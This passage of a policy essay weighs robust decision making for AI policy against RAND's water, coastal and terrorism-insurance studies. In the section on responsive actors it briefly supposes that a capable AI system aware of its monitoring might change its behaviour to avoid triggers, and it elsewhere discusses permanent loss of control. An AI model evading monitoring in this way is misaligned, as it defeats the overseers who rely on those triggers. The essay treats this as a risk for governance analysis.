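In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River, which together manage its dams, began studying whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. Nearly 40 million people depend on it. RAND first tried robust decision making in a pilot, and the bureau then adopted it for the main study, published in 2012. The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow, based on past records and climate models, with six levels of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures.

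One aim was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. That aim was in danger when both the Colorado River's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its average flow during an eight-year drought fell below 13 million. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already contains such conditions.

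The states and other parties assembled four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse of wastewater and desalination. The computer model added the measures in each package one at a time, starting the next whenever the level of Lake Mead, the level of Lake Powell upstream, or the flow over the past five years fell below a trigger. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. A package of only the measures most parties accepted cost less but protected the lake less. Parties in the basin then began developing the measures that had the least regret.

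The study also found many futures in which none of the packages would be enough. In follow-up work, RAND researchers estimated that if planners thought a severe decline in supply was about 30 percent likely, they should look for larger changes, such as water markets. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the severity and length of the basin's drought as unexpected, although many of the futures in the 2012 study were much drier than recent decades. Modeling a bad future may not be enough to make seven states prepare for it.

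### Louisiana's coast

Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) chooses restoration and flood-protection projects for a coast that is losing land. It published plans in 2012, 2017 and 2023 and is preparing one for 2029. A planning tool that RAND helped develop selects the projects that achieve the most with the available money and sediment. According to *Louisiana's 2012 Coastal Master Plan*, the 2012 plan should reduce potential storm-surge damage by 5.3 to 18 billion dollars and stop the net loss of land after 20 years.

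Louisiana's coastal planning made much more limited use of RDM than the two water studies did. The 2012 modelers used three environmental scenarios, two of which gave similar results in most cases. Groves, Sharon and Knopman (2012), in *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration*, wrote that the state needed more analysis across scenarios to ensure that its sequence of projects was robust.

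Louisiana later did more of this. CPRA (2021) planned to have the planning tool search for a set of projects that performs well across the scenarios, and to model the coast again halfway through with the early projects in place. CPRA's *Planning Tool Methods and Results* (2023) confirms that the 2023 plan included both steps. Wilson (2025), in *Decision Framework and Planning Tool*, shows why the search matters. When analysts ranked the projects under two environmental scenarios, some ranked higher under one, some under the other, and some about the same under both. A state that planned for only one scenario would have bought some of the wrong projects if the other came true. Louisiana has considered robustness in its planning for more than a decade, though it never had thousands of futures to search.

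### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government pays part of the losses from very large attacks for insurers that offer this cover. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether it cost or saved taxpayers money.

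A government program that pays part of insurers' losses from attacks can save taxpayers money, because Congress may feel obliged to help owners who have no insurance. In an invented example, an attack does 20 billion dollars of damage. Without the program, 12 billion of it is uninsured. With the program, 6 billion is uninsured and the government pays insurers 0.6 billion. If Congress compensates a share c of uninsured losses, taxpayers pay 12c billion without the program and 6c + 0.6 billion with it, so the program saves them money whenever c is above 10 percent.

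The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury could not represent uncertainty about what a future Congress would do, so they set c to zero and concluded that the law would be costly. RAND researchers varied c from 0 to 100 percent and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were c and the likelihood of an attack causing more than 40 billion dollars in losses, about twice the losses of 2001. The program saved taxpayers money over most of the range of c, and almost any value except zero would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and his co-authors say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though nobody can show that Congress would otherwise have let the law lapse.

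Dixon, Lempert and colleagues also tested a change to the law in *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (2007). They found that requiring insurers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with no other change, would help little and could damage the market for ordinary terrorism cover. They then looked for a version that avoided these problems. In Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007), Lempert recommends a firm limit on insurers' total losses and a lower deductible for insurers.

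Later analysis has supported the findings. LaTourrette and Clancy (2014), in *The Impact on Federal Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to Expire*, estimated that the program stops saving taxpayers money once losses reach about 50 billion dollars, close to the earlier estimate of 40 billion. But no attack had tested the program when Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2017) noted, in *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, that a truly devastating one had yet to happen.

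None of these cases has a control group. Officials changed their plans after seeing the results, but nobody knows how a similar agency would have done with an ordinary forecast.

### Do scenarios change what people choose?

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran a controlled experiment on part of this question. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that would meet several goals despite large uncertainties. The fishery was imaginary, and participants set catch limits with an interactive computer tool, according to Columbia University's project description of the same title. One version of the tool gave best-estimate probabilities for the uncertainties, and the other presented them as a set of alternative scenarios.

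The scenario and forecast groups explored the options in a similar way, but the scenario group significantly more often chose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainty, mainly because it paid more attention to the worst futures.

The experiment shows that the way uncertainty is presented affects decisions, but not that the scenario group decided better. A participant who chose a robust strategy may have given up some of the average catch to avoid an unlikely disaster if the probabilities were right, but avoided a serious mistake if they were badly wrong. Officials may likewise choose differently when they see early AGI as one of four scenarios than when they see its chance as a percentage, so analysts should probably show both.

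There is little other evidence. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment and found three, all with students. Two looked at its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a question was framed and more satisfied with their decisions.

### No validated model of an AI transition

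The Inland Empire team could check its water model against temperature and rainfall records from 1980 to 2003. No comparable record exists for AI, because no country has gone through a transition to AI that outperforms people, with or without a treaty. Every formula that links an AI policy to its outcome therefore rests on judgment.

The best reply is that RDM requires less of a model than forecasting does. The terrorism model couldn't be checked against attacks of the size that mattered either. It was still useful because it showed that the whole dispute depended on assumptions about what a future Congress would do, which people could then debate.

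*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic problems in fisheries management to show that choosing a model by forecast accuracy, the usual test, can sometimes lead to worse results for the fishery. Suppose one model predicts next year's fish stock to within 5 percent as long as boats catch the usual amount, but does not include the point at which the stock collapses. Someone deciding whether to double the catch needs a model that includes the collapse, even if its forecasts are wrong by 15 percent.

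This reply has limits. Fisheries scientists know a lot about how fish reproduce, so both models are at least plausible. With AI, people disagree even about whether some policies, such as a pause that ends early, help or harm. If two defensible models give opposite answers, an analyst can at most report the assumption that separates them. That would tell researchers what to study next, but a minister who has to decide this month would still have to choose between the models.

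### Rivals and AI systems that respond to the plan

Rainfall in California does not depend on how much water an agency recycles. But a rival government can read an AI plan and change its own, and a capable AI system that knows how people monitor it might behave differently to avoid setting off a trigger.

Defenders of RDM can reply that the response is one more uncertainty and that analysts can vary it like any other. The terrorism study is only a partial precedent for this, because it treated insurers, property owners, politicians and terrorists in different ways. The researchers used an economic model in which insurers and their customers responded to the program. They varied the generosity of Congress over its whole range. For the terrorists, they took estimates of the likelihood of attacks from a company that supplies risk data to insurers and scaled those estimates up and down, so no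 terrorist in the model chose a different target because of the insurance.

That simplification was reasonable, because a building's insurance policy probably has little effect on whether someone attacks it. An AI agreement, however, is meant to change what the other side does. The terrorism case therefore supports the reply when opponents would behave much the same under every strategy, but the hard case for AI is when their behavior depends on the strategy chosen.

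Earlier runs of the example plan gave both variants the same delay in each future, but the delay could depend on the variant. The other government might see extra research teams starting work at once, conclude that its partner expects the agreement to fail, and leave a year sooner than it would have under delay-first. Or the extra teams might make it harder to gain anything by cheating, so it stays a year longer. If research goes as planned, the hedged variant gets more work done in the following cases.

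| Effect of hedging on the agreement | Hedged does better if delay-first would have had |
|---|---|
| Ends it a year sooner | less than one year of delay |
| None | less than two years |
| Extends it by a year | less than three years |

For example, if delay-first gets a year and a half of delay, its S is 0.625. Hedged scores 0.6875 with the same delay, but 0.5625 if the agreement ends a year sooner. Running thousands of futures with the same delay for both variants would never reveal this reversal.

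The reply is stronger if each future includes a separate response by the rival to each strategy. Analysts can also have people play the rival to find responses that nobody had thought to include, and RAND's crisis exercises are well suited to this. This should work tolerably well for governments, because former officials know how governments behave. Nobody has similar experience of AI systems more capable than people, so it would be safer to assume those systems will make the most damaging response they can and test whether the plan survives it.

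### One shock that breaks several assumptions

The usual sampling methods combine the values of different uncertainties at random, although the conditions behind real failures often share a cause. For example, the three conditions that made the Inland Empire plan fail could all result from a drier climate.

Suppose a quarrel between governments shortens the delay in the example plan and also slows the research. Research goes as planned with the full delay and at half speed with no delay, and in general r = 0.5 + 0.5p. The next table compares the results of delay-first in this case with its results in the earlier case, where p and r vary separately over the same ranges.

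| Result for delay-first | p and r vary separately | p and r move together |
|---|---|---|
| All the work finished | 5% of futures | 16% |
| Less than a quarter of the work done | 10% | 18% |

Very good and very bad results both become more common, so an analyst who sampled p and r separately would understate the chances of both disaster and complete success.

*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines the same problem for the hundreds of holders of water rights in the Colorado River Basin. It compares four ways of sampling futures. Assuming that the uncertain factors are independent and spread evenly over their ranges can affect which factors look most important and which policies look most robust.

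The analyst can answer this objection by adding the shock to the model. The quarrel becomes an uncertainty with a severity from 0 to 1 that affects both p and r. This works for any shock that somebody has thought of. For other shocks, the analyst can run the futures twice, once with the uncertainties independent and once with them moving together, and see whether the preferred strategy changes.

### Failures that nobody can revise

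Most of the improvement in the Inland Empire plan came from reviewing it every five years. That works for water because a shortage is expensive but does not prevent the next review. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, they may not be able to review the plan again.

Suppose a plan has a hidden flaw with a 10 percent chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, and the signpost takes three years to reveal the flaw. The chance of a disaster before anyone can revise the plan is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If the disaster were reversible, the same flaw would cause at most three bad years.

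Signposts can also take far longer than three years. The follow-up to the Colorado study simulated a planner who starts in 2012 with a 25 percent belief that the river is heading for a severe decline, 50 percent in a milder one and 25 percent in neither. The simulated river does decline severely. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the futures without a decline, but is still not certain whether the decline is the severe one or the milder one.

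One good reply is that learning can happen inside the model, where a failed plan uses only computing time, so planners can revise a plan many times before anyone adopts it. Another is that planners can place their triggers before the steps they cannot undo, such as giving an AI system control of its own training. Both replies assume that planners know which steps are irreversible. When they don't, they are like the town beside the lake, and small steps are the best protection, though a government in a race may find it hard to keep to them.

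Analysts should at least report irreversible losses separately, because an average would hide them, as it does with flood deaths.

### Analysis slower than AI progress

The Colorado study took about two years, while the AI Futures Project's forecast dates jumped in less than three months. A two-year study of an AI plan could finish after the decision it was meant to inform. Many organisations also already cannot afford to build the model that RDM requires.

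A change of forecast doesn't require a new study if the original study covered a wide enough range. If the analyst had tested arrival dates from 2026 to 2065, they could find the existing runs for 2027 in minutes. New runs are necessary only when somebody thinks of an uncertainty or a response that the model leaves out.

For those cases, language models may speed up the work. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that guide a language model from a plain description of a problem to a working simulation. The model first identifies the actions, goals, uncertainties and relationships. It then suggests other perspectives on the problem, combines everything into one specification and writes it as a Python program that runs in the EMA Workbench. People check and correct each stage.

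They tested this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on the lake problem and on a problem in which a wind-power producer has to decide how much electricity to offer in a market without knowing how hard the wind will blow. In both cases, the model produced an acceptable program after a few rounds of correction.

The result is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The lake problem is a standard exercise with published code, which the language model may have seen in training. Pei and colleagues chose the electricity problem partly to address this, since earlier studies had modeled it in different ways. But they already knew what a correct answer to each problem looked like and could see when the program was wrong. An analyst who asks a language model to write a model of an AI treaty has no known answer to check it against. Pei and colleagues also describe language models as unreliable in long chains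 of reasoning and better suited to helping planners than to replacing them.

Language models could cut the time it takes to write a simulation from months to days, but programming may not have been the slowest step in the older cases. The Inland Empire team needed four workshops to agree on the problem and discuss the results, and seven states had to settle on four packages of measures. How long such negotiations take depends on the people involved. A government that wants quick answers in a crisis should hold the workshops and agree on the measures beforehand, then use language models to update the simulation when something changes.

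### Who chooses the ranges

A study's sponsor can influence its result by deciding which futures are plausible. An AI company that wanted its safety plan to look robust could leave out futures in which safety research goes slowly. The Budget Office and the Treasury determined their answer in the same way, probably unintentionally, when they set Congress's generosity to zero.

The terrorism study also offers the best reply. The researchers drew a chart with the two disputed quantities on its axes and marked the region where the program saved money. Any member of Congress could find the point that matched their own beliefs and see whether the program would save money there. Widening the axes would have extended the chart without moving the boundary. The researchers did not report the percentage of runs in which the program saved money, which would have depended on the ranges they chose.

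For an AI agreement, the chart's axes might be the share of hidden computing power and the speed of safety research. The chart works only if two or three quantities decide the result, as they did in the terrorism and Inland Empire studies. If eight quantities matter equally, no chart can show their combined effect, and readers would have to trust a percentage instead.

Analysts can also have a computer search for futures that contradict their conclusions. RAND researchers once compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, using a model with 30 uncertain quantities. They concluded that combining the two was usually the most robust policy, but they had examined only six of the quantities. They then had a program search the others for futures that would contradict this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. A sponsor's opponents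 could run the same search on an AI plan if the sponsor publishes the model.

### One model for everyone

All 23,508 Colorado futures went through a single simulator, the bureau's own. This let the seven states argue about the river instead of about whose software was right, but any mistake in the simulator affected every state's plans. AI policy institutes that share a model would face the same risk. So would institutes that build separate models with the same language model, because it may leave out the same things each time.

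Lempert recommends using several models that represent different views of a problem, but the number of models is a poor guide to how different they are. The 100 climate models in the minimax regret study came from only 14 components, combined in every possible way, so anything missing from all the components would be missing from every model.

The teams' independence matters more than how many there are. Two teams that start from different disciplines and don't see each other's work until both have finished would probably catch more errors than ten teams that adapt the same program. One of the two could write its first draft without a language model. Independent work costs more and takes longer, which is a problem when speed matters. A sensible compromise is to build the independent models in advance and keep them up to date, so that in a crisis the teams only need to run them and compare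 the results.

### What a credible application would need

A government would have good reason to take an RDM study of an AI plan seriously if the study met these conditions:

- An official who can act on the result commissions it and says what counts as failure before anyone runs the model, as the Inland Empire agency did.
- The plan's critics choose some of the ranges and supply at least one model of their own. For a pause, that should include a model in which breaking the agreement leaves the world in more danger than having none.
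- Rivals can respond differently to each strategy, and at least one uncertainty is a shock that affects several others.
- The analysts count irreversible losses separately. Every trigger comes early enough for the response to take effect before the step that it is supposed to prevent.
- The main result is the set of beliefs that would justify rejecting the plan, stated in quantities that people can argue about.
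- The model and the runs are public, or open to an outside reviewer where they contain secrets, and someone can add a new future and have the results within days.

The condition on critics will probably be the hardest to meet, because people who think a plan is dangerous have little reason to help its supporters test it. They might agree if both sides promised beforehand to publish the results, whatever they were.

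None of the four cases met every condition, and the Louisiana plan began with only three scenarios. The Colorado study also started small, with a pilot that the bureau could have abandoned if it had not been useful. Studying all of Plan A would be an ambitious first attempt. It would be more manageable to start with one decision, such as how much inspection to pay for in the first year of an agreement.
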